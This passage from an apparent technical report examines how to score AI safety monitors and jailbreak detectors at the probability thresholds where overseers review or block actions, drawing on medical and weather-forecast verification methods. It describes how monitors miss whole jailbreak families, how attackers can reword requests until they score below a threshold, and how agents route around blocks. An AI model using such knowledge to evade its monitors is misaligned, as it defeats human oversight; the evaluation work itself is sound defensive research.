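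Zhu and colleagues warn that without strict propriety, a faulty model can tie with the true one however much data the evaluator collects. They simulated a well-calibrated model and an overconfident copy that raised every risk above 30% and lowered every risk below 30%. At a threshold of 30%, both had a net benefit of 0.384. A score with some weight at every threshold separated them, but only narrowly, with 0.073 for the original and 0.076 for the copy.

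The tie is correct if all users act at exactly 30%, because the two models then lead to the same decision about every patient. It becomes a problem when someone with a different threshold adopts one of the models, or when the original users change their threshold.

An evaluator worried about this can keep a little weight on every threshold. If the band gets 90% of the weight and the other 10% is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the score is strictly proper. B still comes first at 0.00558, followed by D at 0.00594, and C moves slightly ahead of A (0.00788 against 0.00790). But the result again depends partly on thresholds at which nobody acts.

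### How much the choice of band matters

The choice between B and D is sensitive to where the band lies.

| Band | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 0.00828 | 0.00460 | 0.00565 | 0.00705 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.00825 | 0.00575 | 0.00825 | 0.00619 |
| 15% to 25% | 0.00800 | 0.00600 | 0.00800 | 0.00600 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.00750 | 0.00650 | 0.00750 | 0.00563 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.00475 | 0.00409 | 0.00458 | 0.00372 |

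B and D tie when cost is averaged from 15% to 25%, and D wins from 20% to 30%. No monitor gives a score between 10% and 30% (B's score is exactly 30%), so every cost curve is a straight line between those thresholds, and the average over a band equals the cost at its midpoint. Any band in this region therefore favours B if its midpoint is below 20% and D if it is above. Overseers who don't know whether their threshold is above or below 20% can't choose between these two monitors by averaging, and shouldn't give much weight to a small lead for either. They can still reject A and C, which lose to B in every row of the table.

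C does much better in the first row, because anyone with a threshold of 8% or less acts on its higher group. Its miscalibration therefore does no harm at those thresholds, but above 8% C provides none of the benefit that B does.

Flores and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they reworked the cancer-surgery examples of Assel and colleagues with a band of thresholds from 5% to 20%. At a threshold of 5%, operating on everyone had a net benefit of 0.16, against 0.10 for the specific test. At 20%, operating on everyone had no net benefit, while the specific test still had 0.09. Averaged over the band, the specific test did slightly better. An evaluator who cares only about patients with a 5% threshold would call that ranking a mistake, but it's correct if thresholds do extend to 20%.

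### Separate weights for review and blocking

Most monitors trigger more than one response. Suppose people review an action at one probability and the software blocks it at a higher one. Each step is a separate yes-or-no decision. Reviewing a safe action wastes some amount of money and reviewing a dangerous one saves some. Blocking it as well wastes a further amount if the action is safe and saves a further amount if it is dangerous. Each step has its own cost ratio, and its stakes are the two amounts added together. The total avoidable cost is then

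(stakes of review) × R(review threshold) + (stakes of blocking) × R(blocking threshold).

This is another weighted average of R(c), with weight at two thresholds instead of one. If the thresholds aren't known exactly, the evaluator can use a band for each, and the combined score is still proper. Weather services use a related method for warnings with several levels.

Adding a second response can change which monitor is best. Suppose the review thresholds still run from 10% to 25%, and the blocking thresholds run from 50% to 70%. B's highest score is 30%, so it would never lead to a block, and its average loss over the blocking thresholds is 0.0040. D's is 0.0030, because the software can block the 25 actions that D scores at 100%. B is better for review by 0.00044, but D is better for blocking by 0.00100, so D is the better monitor overall if the stakes of blocking are more than about 44%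 of the stakes of review.

### A case where the ranking reversed

Flores and colleagues tested the bounded score on predictions of breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but disagree on how high the risk should be. The historical threshold is 1.66%, a US expert panel now recommends 3%, and researchers often use 2%. The band from 1.66% to 3% covers all three.

The paper compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and one of these had an internal decision threshold of 2% during training. The last two rows of the table give the paper's own figures for the band, which are on a different scale from the averages above.

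| Measure | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Bounded log loss | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified XGBoost model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss, but within the band its bounded Brier score is 18% lower than the others'. Flores and colleagues report that it keeps its lead if the band's endpoints shift moderately. It does so badly on the full-range scores because its losses rise steeply at higher thresholds, which a doctor deciding about tamoxifen would never use.

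This is good evidence that the choice of score can decide which model an evaluator picks, but weaker evidence that the modified model is worth using. All four models are poor at ranking women by risk, and the comparison doesn't include giving tamoxifen to everyone, which a decision curve would normally show. The published figures also have no margins of error.

### Beta weights instead of a band

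A band has hard edges, so an overseer who acts at 10% counts fully while one who acts at 9% doesn't count at all. Zhu and colleagues instead use a smooth weight shaped like a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable settings. They suggest Beta(2, 8) or Beta(3, 15) for a decision in which a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Both peak at 12.5%, but Beta(3, 15) is narrower and suits a group whose members have similar views. Because these curves put some weight on every threshold, the resulting score is strictly proper.

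One of their simulations shows the benefit. They made two flawed copies of a calibrated model, one that overstated the risks above 50% and one that understated the risks below 50%. Both copies had the same Brier score. When thresholds were weighted by Beta(2, 5), which favours low ones, the first copy scored 0.1077, close to the calibrated model's 0.1068, while the second copy scored 0.1227. People who act at low probabilities would mostly make the same decisions with the first copy as with the calibrated model, but the second would lead them to miss cases.

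Another example uses data on 3,384 biopsies from men with prostate cancer that doctors were monitoring. One model was trained on the real biopsy results. A second was trained on results with simulated errors but had an extra simulated predictor. The second model ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.76, but overestimated their risk. On half the Brier score, where lower is better, the first model scored 0.076 and the second 0.078, but the difference was not statistically clear. With thresholds weighted by Beta(3, 15), the first model scored 0.084 and the second 0.095, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

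Flores and colleagues object that Beta weights require information experts can't supply. A doctor may be able to say that no reasonable patient would want a biopsy when the risk is below 5% or wait when it is above 30%, but can hardly say how spread out the thresholds are in between. The location of the peak also depends on the scale. Beta(2, 8) peaks at 12.5% when plotted against probability but at 20%, which is also its average, when plotted against log-odds. An overseer who asks for a weight "centred on 12.5%" may not realise that less than half of it falls between 10% and 25%, and that 30% of it lies above 25%.

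Zhu and colleagues imply that the details of the curve seldom matter. In their prostate data, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) ranked the models in the same order, and they recommend trying several curves. The invented monitors support this, since B beats D by 0.0056 to 0.0060 with Beta(2, 8) and by 0.0056 to 0.0062 with Beta(3, 15). The band is easier to explain and debate because it is set by two numbers that overseers understand. A smooth curve is more useful when an evaluator has data on many people's thresholds, for instance from reviewers' decisions.

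### Averaging net benefit instead

Readers used to decision curves might prefer to average net benefit over the band, as Talluri and Shete proposed. Net benefit equals the base rate minus R(c) ÷ (1 − c), so its average gives more weight to R(c) at higher thresholds. The order stays the same from 10% to 25%, where B averages a net benefit of 29.8 catches per 10,000 actions and D averages 25. From 15% to 25%, B and D tie on average R(c), but D has a slightly higher average net benefit, at 25 compared with 24.8 for B.

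The disagreement arises because the two averages hold different quantities constant. Flores and colleagues argue that patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad treatment's side effects are. R(c) fits this case because it keeps the loss from an untreated disease constant and lets the burden of treatment vary with the threshold. Net benefit instead gives every true positive the same value after subtracting the burden of treatment. Patients who mind treatment more gain less from it, so averaging their net benefits combines quantities in different units.

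Their argument holds only if a miss is equally bad for everyone, as they acknowledge. That may be true of overseers who guard the same database but have different amounts of time for reviews, but it isn't true of a bank and a games studio that pay their reviewers the same and would suffer different amounts of harm from an incident. For those two, the evaluator should measure losses in reviews, which means averaging R(c) ÷ c. Zhu and colleagues derive the corresponding form of net benefit, which takes acting on every case as its starting point. Over thresholds from 15% to 25%, this average puts B ahead of D, with a loss equivalent to 304 reviews per 10,000 actions against 308 for D.

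At any single threshold, all three versions rank the monitors the same way. Their rankings can differ only when the evaluator averages over thresholds on both sides of a crossing. The differences here are about 1%, far less than the effect of moving the band by five percentage points, so the evaluator should first settle where the band lies.

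## How weather services score forecasts by the thresholds that trigger action

Weather services warn the public when the chance of a storm or flood passes a set level, so they have had to learn how to score forecasts at those levels and to be careful about which cases they score. After a disaster, newspapers praise the experts who predicted it and blame those who didn't. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after disasters rewards exaggeration, because anyone who always predicts disaster will be right in every case that is judged. Forecasters then have to choose between an honest forecast and one that will look good after a disaster.

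### Judging forecasts only by disasters

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated quantity that was only partly predictable and had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information honestly. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the honest forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the honest forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. This reversal disappeared when the quantity was highly predictable, so the problem is more serious when outcomes are hard to predict.

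An evaluator who tests a monitor only on known incidents makes the same mistake. On the 100 dangerous actions alone, monitor B has a Brier score of 0.69. If its developer raised the 30% scores to 90%, B's score would improve to 0.40, and a monitor that scored every action at 100% would get a perfect 0. Over all 10,000 actions, the same change would worsen B's Brier score from 0.0082 to 0.0154.

Incidents are still useful for measuring the true-positive rate, provided the evaluator also measures false alarms on ordinary traffic at the same threshold. Evaluators can also safely select cases by the monitor's own score, for example by checking how many of the actions it scored above 10% were dangerous. Lerch and colleagues object only to selecting cases by outcome.

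Giving dangerous cases extra weight is a milder form of the same error. Suppose each dangerous action counts ten times in a Brier score. For an action with a true 5% chance of being dangerous, the report with the best expected score is then

(10 × 0.05) ÷ (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 34%.

Training a monitor on that score would teach it to report 34% when it should report 5%. Everyone with a threshold between 10% and 25% would then review actions they should have left alone.

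### Weighting the amount of rain

Meteorologists have a proper way to emphasise extreme events, but it uses a different kind of threshold from the one at which an overseer acts. A rainfall forecast usually covers many possible amounts. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that at most z millimetres will fall, and let y be the amount that does fall. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

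CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each amount z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question of whether the rain will exceed z, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible amount. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each of them by a weight:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Suppose the weight is 1 above 50 mm and 0 below. An honest forecaster gives a 70% chance of 20 mm, a 20% chance of 60 mm and a 10% chance of 100 mm. This forecast scores 21.3 if 80 mm falls and 1.3 if 10 mm falls (lower is better). An alarmist who is certain of 100 mm scores 20 if 80 mm falls, slightly better than the honest forecaster, but 50 if 10 mm falls. The score therefore still penalizes exaggeration on dry days. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the honest forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 on a twCRPS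 restricted to the top 5% of outcomes.

The weight w(z) sets how much each amount of rain counts toward the score. At each amount, though, the Brier score inside the integral gives equal weight to people who act at a 10% chance and people who act at a 90% chance. An evaluator who cares about residents who would evacuate at a 20% chance of more than 50 mm therefore has to choose one weight for the rainfall amount and another for the probability.

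Most AI monitors estimate only whether an action is dangerous, so they don't forecast an amount that a score could weight. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, note that established scores for yes-or-no events are enough when only the occurrence of an event matters. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) would become useful if a monitor also forecast how much damage an action might do. For example, a monitor might estimate how many customer records a command would expose, and its overseers might care only about leaks of more than 1,000.

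Allen and colleagues compare the twCRPS with an outcome-weighted version that scores only the predicted severity, and only when an extreme event happens. That version is proper, but it gives the same score to a forecaster who gave the event a 1% chance and one who gave it 90%, if they agreed on how severe it would be. This would be a serious gap for monitors, because overseers need to know that a leak is likely before its size matters. Allen and colleagues recommend the twCRPS, or a closely related score, for high-impact weather.

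Weighting can also make it harder to tell good forecasts from mediocre ones. In the simulation above, someone who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019, barely worse than the honest forecaster's 0.018. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that made extremes too likely. When the weights were concentrated on the far tail, tests based on weighted scores detected the difference much less often than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score. The comparison favoured the logarithmic score because one forecast was exactly right, which rarely happens in practice. An evaluator who uses a weighted score should still check whether the data can distinguish between the candidate forecasts.

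### The Australian thunderstorm forecasts

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) studies thresholds on the probability itself, which are closer to the ones that matter for monitors. It evaluates the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Each forecast gave the chance of at least one lightning strike within 10 km of a point over 24 hours. The Bureau also issues a thunderstorm outlook to emergency services and others, with three categories: "nil" below 10%, "possible" from 10% to 30%, and "likely" from 30% up.

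Meteorologists made the official forecast by editing an automated one by hand. They first changed the probabilities to match the outlook, for instance by capping them at 29% where the outlook was "possible". Then, over most of the tropics, they raised the chance of thunderstorms to at least 30% wherever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, which made a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast.

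Whether the editing helped depended on the probability at which the user acts. Loveday and colleagues used a Murphy diagram to compare the official day-ahead forecast with the automated one. The official forecast was better for users who act at about 10% or at 30% to 53%, but worse for those who act at 22% to 29%.

They attribute the poor results just below 30% to the cap. But lowering a forecast from 40% to 29% makes no difference to someone who acts at 28%, because they act either way. The icon rule is a more likely cause. It raised forecasts of 20% or 25% to 30%, so people with thresholds in between took precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The automated forecasts already overstated the risk in this region, so many of those precautions would have been wasted.

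The overall ranking also depended on the score. The official forecast had a better Brier score than the automated one, but the automated forecast came out slightly ahead when Loveday and colleagues counted only the two outlook thresholds, with equal weight. They set the upper threshold at 29.5% because the Bureau rounds its forecasts to whole percentages. If they had set it half a percentage point higher, at exactly 30%, and counted only forecasts above that as warnings, the official forecast would have won whatever the weights, because the forecasts that the icon rule had raised to 30% would no longer have counted as warnings.

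The meteorologists' three-category outlook did much better than either forecast on the two-threshold score, and about as well as a new automated system the Bureau was testing. The meteorologists had already matched the official forecast to the outlook, so their later edits, mainly the icon rule, probably removed most of the outlook's advantage from the official forecast.

Developers of monitors could easily repeat this mistake. If a dashboard shows a red flag at 30%, someone may be tempted to raise some scores to 30% to trigger it. Anyone who uses the same scores with a 20% threshold would then get extra false alarms. It would be safer to leave the probabilities unchanged and give the flag its own rule.

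### Scoring warnings with several levels

Many weather warnings have tiers, such as "heavy rain" and "very heavy rain". Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) developed a score for these in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, after finding that common measures could encourage bad warnings. For example, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's yearly targets for fire weather warnings were to catch at least 70% of events and keep false warnings to at most 40% of those issued. If a region is comfortably above 70% near the end of the year but half its warnings have been false, its forecasters have the best chance of meeting both targets if they warn only when a fire weather event is almost certain.

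Another popular measure, the critical success index, divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It ranks forecasters in the same order as F1 and has the same hidden threshold, which falls as forecasts get worse. Forecasts several days ahead are usually less accurate, so a service that maximised this index would issue warnings at lower probabilities several days ahead than closer to the event. Taggart and colleagues argue that many services would want a higher threshold for early warnings, to avoid having to withdraw them.

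Their replacement, the Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score, fixes the ratio between the penalties for a miss and a false alarm. They used it to compare rainfall warnings for 110 places in New South Wales over two years, with warning thresholds at 50 mm and 100 mm. A miss was penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn when the chance of reaching a threshold is at least 25%. At the 50 mm threshold, the penalty is 0.25 for a false alarm and 0.75 for a miss. At 100 mm, the penalties are four times as large, at 1 and 3. A forecast that is wrong about both thresholds receives both penalties.

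| Warning issued | Rain that fell | Penalty | Cases, automated system | Cases, meteorologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Heavy | 0.75 | 259 | 165 |
| None | Very heavy | 3.75 | 37 | 13 |
| Heavy | Very heavy | 3 | 50 | 36 |
| Heavy | Neither | 0.25 | 199 | 451 |
| Very heavy | Heavy | 1 | 15 | 74 |
| Very heavy | Neither | 1.25 | 6 | 80 |
| Total penalty | | | 555 | 567 |

The automated system's total penalty was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty but only 49% of the meteorologists'. If a miss had counted as four times as bad as a false alarm instead of three, the same warnings would have given the meteorologists the lower penalty, 529 compared with 573 for the automated system.

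This example has two rainfall thresholds and one probability threshold. The thunderstorm study instead used FIRM with one event and two probability thresholds. Scoring a monitor for both review and blocking gives the same kind of sum.

A forecaster who warns more often can get a better FIRM score, but only when the extra catches outweigh the extra false alarms. In a simulated wind-warning service, scores' *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score* raises every predicted wind speed by 5%. The penalty for false alarms rises from 0.028 to 0.047, but the penalty for misses falls from 0.057 to 0.029, so the total penalty falls. Raising the forecasts helps because the service was supposed to warn at a 30% chance, and a single best guess of the wind speed is too low for that.

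### Combining certainty and severity

FIRM uses the same cost ratio for every tier of rainfall, although a warning about a catastrophe may be worth issuing at a lower probability than one about a nuisance. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, allow the ratio to vary. A risk matrix is a grid of severity against certainty, with a warning colour in each cell. The UK Met Office pioneered the use of such grids for weather warnings.

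Taggart and Wilke use an invented river town as an example. At 3 m, the river floods a causeway, and residents think a miss is as bad as a false alarm, so the town should warn at a 50% chance. At 4 m, the school has to close and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 25%. At 6 m, the river breaches a levee and a miss is four times as bad, which lowers it to 20%. The residents also rate the stakes of the three decisions in the ratio 1 to 3 to 10.

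The evaluator scores a warning by checking whether the forecast was on the right side of the threshold for each river height. The penalty is the threshold probability for a false alarm and one minus that probability for a miss, multiplied by the stakes. If the town issues its highest warning and the river stops at 5 m, the penalty is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If it issues only the middle warning and the river reaches 6.5 m, the penalty is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

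The full risk-matrix score works in the same way but can include every combination of severity and probability threshold:

score = sum of (weight × penalty) over all combinations.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving each severity the certainty rating that matches the probability they believe. In a Sydney rainfall example with probability thresholds of 10%, 40% and 70%, a forecaster rates more than 100 mm as "likely" (40% to 70%), and both more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm as "possible" (10% to 40%). Then 136 mm falls. The forecaster gets a penalty of 0.3 for staying below 70% on the event that happened, and 0.1 for going above 10% on each of the two that didn't. The total penalty is 0.5 if every combination of severity and threshold has a weight of 1. Rating all three as "unlikely" (below 10%) would have given a penalty of 1.8.

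The severity categories have to be nested, so that "moderate" means moderate or worse. Suppose a service warns at 10%, and its forecaster treats moderate, severe and extreme rain as separate categories, each with a 9% chance. No category reaches the threshold, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A monitor with separate scores for minor, serious and irreversible damage would have the same flaw unless each score covered damage of that severity or worse.

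The choice of weights can still decide the winner. Taggart and Wilke compared forecasts of the rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, using one day of readings from 177 rain gauges. With equal weights, a European set of forecasts beat an Australian one. When they counted only whether the forecast gave at least a 10% chance of moderate or worse rain, the Australian set won. One day's rain can't show which system is better in general, but it does show that someone who picks the weights after seeing the results could pick the winner. Taggart and Wilke therefore want services to fix the weights before the evaluation and tell forecasters what they are.

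### An AI rainfall model against a conventional one

In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) used the twCRPS to compare two rainfall models at US weather stations over 32 months. GraphCast is a neural network trained on past weather, with a grid spacing of roughly 25 km. HRRR is a conventional model that simulates atmospheric physics on a 3 km grid. To evaluate forecasts of extremes, Loveday and Hertneky gave weight only to six-hour totals above each station's 99th percentile.

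| What the score compares | All rainfall (CRPS) | Extreme rainfall (twCRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Single grid points | HRRR better in the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short range |

When Loveday and Hertneky compared single grid points, GraphCast scored better than HRRR on extremes, even though it predicted heavy rain far less often than heavy rain fell. A detailed model may predict a storm of the right strength in slightly the wrong place. It is then penalized twice, for the false alarm and for the nearby miss, while a smoother model that predicts no storm is penalized only for the miss. Loveday and Hertneky reduced this effect by treating all the grid points around a weather station as possible forecasts for that station. When they used areas of similar size for both models, HRRR scored better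 on extremes at short range, perhaps because it uses radar data.

Scoring an AI agent's steps one at a time can create the same double penalty. Suppose a monitor flags the command that prepares a data theft but not the next one, which sends the data. A step-by-step score might count a false alarm and a miss, although a reviewer who opened the task would have caught the theft in time. This double penalty and the build-up of false alarms over many steps are both reasons to score whole tasks when reviewers see whole tasks.

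### Training on a weighted score

Developers can also use a weighted score to train a model. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical correction to the Met Office's two-day-ahead forecasts for 124 British weather stations, using either the ordinary CRPS or a twCRPS that covered only high winds. They then tested the results on later data.

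Training on winds above the 90th percentile improved the twCRPS for those winds by about 1.3% on average, but made the ordinary CRPS 2.9% or 3.6% worse, depending on the type of probability curve. With the 80th percentile, the twCRPS improved by 0.8% on average and the ordinary CRPS worsened by less. The correction was a simple formula that couldn't fit every wind speed well, so emphasising the extremes reduced errors there but increased them for ordinary winds.

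Wessel and colleagues found a better compromise by training on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS. One version kept nearly all of the gain at the extremes, while the overall loss fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. They also averaged the forecasts of two separately trained models, giving 60% of the weight to the ordinary one, and again kept most of the gain. This second method is easier to adjust because changing the weights doesn't require retraining.

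Wessel and colleagues also tested a score that gave more weight to days when strong winds occurred. On winds above the 90th percentile, the resulting model's CRPS was 26% better than the ordinary model's. But its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it predicted extremes far too often. They note that adding extra copies of rare cases to unbalanced training data, a common practice, has a similar effect. A monitor trained on such data may need recalibrating before anyone acts on its probabilities.

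The gains from the proper weighted score were small and required a lot of data. Training on 21 months of forecasts from a single station brought little benefit, and higher wind thresholds needed more stations. These results concern weights on wind speed, so they don't show how well a monitor would do if its developer weighted the intervention band. They still suggest trying a mixture first, such as ordinary log loss plus an extra penalty inside the band.

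### Where monitors differ from the weather

FIRM and the risk-matrix score need only a forecast and an outcome for each case, so evaluators can apply them to monitors unchanged. Evaluators can also estimate uncertainty the way meteorologists do. One storm affects many places, so Loveday and colleagues averaged the score differences across the map before calculating their margins of error. Fifty commands from one attack are related in the same way, and an evaluator who treats them as 50 independent cases will calculate a margin of error that is too small.

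Outcomes are much harder to determine for AI monitors than for weather forecasts. A rain gauge records the same amount whether or not anyone issued a warning, so Taggart and colleagues could check all 78,713 forecasts in New South Wales, including the more than 77,000 that led to no warning. If a monitor blocks a command, nobody sees what the command would have done, and if the monitor lets it through, nobody may check the result, so many cases stay unlabelled.

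Weather services have a similar difficulty when they forecast damage instead of rain. If a town evacuates after a flood warning and nobody is hurt, a count of injuries would make the warning look like a false alarm. The height of the river is a better test because the evacuation doesn't change it. For the same reason, evaluators should ask whether a command was dangerous rather than whether it caused harm, although a person usually has to make that judgement.

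The weather also doesn't respond to the forecast. An attacker who discovers that overseers act at 10% can reword a request until the monitor scores it at 9%. Requests scored at 9% will then be dangerous more than 9% of the time, even if the monitor was well calibrated on earlier traffic. An agent may change its behaviour even without an attacker, as Claude Code does when it looks for another way to do a job after being blocked. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers had already used "forecaster's dilemma" for cases where a forecast changes the outcome, for example by influencing which products a company develops. A weather service can use last summer's storms to choose next summer's forecasting system, but if attackers can probe a monitor, its overseers will need to test it against new attacks.

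## What tests of AI monitors show at operating thresholds

Several recent tests of AI monitors report both a measure of average performance and the share of attacks caught at a low false-alarm rate. In many of these tests, the two measures rank the monitors differently, or a monitor works by one measure and fails by the other. Tehabsim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using jailbreak detectors for the open language models Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

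Four of the detectors use signals from inside the language model. MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. A fifth, a baseline, measures only how unusual the text is. The attacks came from twelve published families, each weighted equally in the averages.

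### High AUROC with few catches

Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it would flag 5% or 1% of harmless prompts from real users. These are some of MTK's results with the 5% cut-off.

| Attack family | Language model | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
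| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |

A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 on a family of attacks and still catch almost none of them, because attacks in one family tend to get similar scores. If every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92. But a detector allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts flags only prompts that score higher than 95% of harmless ones, so it would miss every attack. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

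With a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest AUROC (0.962) but caught only 17.4%. On Llama-2, MTK caught fewer attacks than the simple text baseline (12.5% versus 17.1%), despite its higher AUROC (0.935 versus 0.574). MTK missed every SAA prompt, all of which the baseline caught.

The internal detector with the best AUROC also caught the most attacks on three of the four language models at the 5% budget, but on only one at the 1% budget. AUROC was thus a poor guide to which detector would catch the most attacks at the stricter budget. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the detectors, since they had to adapt two detectors to some of the models.

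### The same detectors in the intervention band

Tehabsim and colleagues didn't calculate expected costs, but their figures allow a rough comparison of MTK and the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK has the better AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) and catches more attacks at the 5% budget (74% against 68%), while the probe catches more at the 1% budget (42% against 17%). The table gives R(c) per 10,000 requests, using each detector's actual false-alarm rates. It assumes that one request in a hundred is an attack, that the twelve attack families are equally common, and that the overseers use whichever of the two cut-offs has the lower expected cost.

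| Threshold | MTK | Linear probe | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 57 | 90 |
| 15% | 69 | 56 | 85 |
| 20% | 78 | 55 | 80 |
| 25% | 77 | 54 | 75 |

The two detectors are about equal for overseers who act at 10%, and the probe is clearly better for the rest of the band. At 25%, MTK is slightly worse than using no monitor. An evaluator who relied on AUROC or on the 5% budget would have chosen MTK.

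At the stricter cut-off, MTK made only three false alarms on 500 harmless prompts and the probe made only two, so the exact losses are uncertain. But the probe would still do better throughout the band if both detectors had false-alarm rates of exactly 1% at the stricter cut-off and 5% at the looser one. The calculation also assumes that the overseers know which cut-off is best for them, which requires a way to convert the detectors' scores into probabilities.

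### One operating point can mislead too

On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts, the higher rate means 11 more false alarms.

Suppose one request in a hundred is an SAA attack, and the overseers act at 10%. With the stricter cut-off, R(c) is 133 per 10,000 requests, worse than the 90 with no monitor. With the looser cut-off, R(c) is 75. An evaluator who reported only the 5% budget would reject a monitor that these overseers could use. For overseers who act at 25%, neither cut-off is worth using, because even perfect detection wouldn't make up for false alarms on 7.6% of harmless requests.

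Detection at one cut-off can also depend on the detector's setup. MTK needs a bank of example prompts for comparison. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank at random and changed nothing else, detection of SAA attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Adding examples that resembled SAA attacks raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same kind of change lowered detection of the others from 47% to between 10% and 14%.

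### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

A false-alarm budget is useful only if the monitor stays within it after deployment. Tehabsim and colleagues first set the cut-offs for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. Because the cut-offs were set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

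The main reason was that real users' prompts, even harmless ones, scored higher than the tidy ones. Setting the cut-offs on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rates back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 97% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3. The higher detection rates had depended on a false-alarm rate well above the budget.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) had more success because its calibration and test data came from the same sources. Its statistical limit on the false-alarm rate held on two collections of harmful conversations. Detection was nearly perfect on one, where the monitor had been trained for the task, but levelled off below 80% on the other, where the monitor was the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard. A reliable threshold therefore limits false alarms but can't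 compensate for scores that don't separate harmful from safe conversations well.

### Guards that reason before they judge

Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this step on detecting unsafe text and answers unsupported by their sources. Reasoning generally improved accuracy but reduced detection at low false-alarm rates. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a Llama model trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning.

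The reasoning made the model more certain of its mistakes. In one example, the model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised this to 99% as it reasoned. When many harmless texts score that high, a cut-off strict enough to avoid flagging them also misses most of the unsafe texts.

If one text in a hundred is unsafe and overseers intervene when the probability that a text is unsafe reaches 10%, the version without reasoning, using the 1% cut-off, reduces expected loss by 29% compared with having no monitor. The reasoning version reduces it by 3%. If overseers intervene at 25%, the version without reasoning still helps a little, while the reasoning version is worse than no monitor. The pattern had exceptions. On one set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the detection of unsupported answers by the model QwQ-32B from 27% to 71%, and averaging the scores from both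 modes raised it to 79%.

Chegini and colleagues also compared scoring text by the probability QwQ-32B gives to the word "unsafe" with asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. When the model answered without reasoning, the word probability caught 30.6% of unsafe text at a 1% false-alarm rate. The stated confidence caught 10.0%, and it caught none on five of the nine datasets. The two scores usually ranked texts in a similar order, but the stated confidences were coarse, so many safe and unsafe texts probably shared the same high value.

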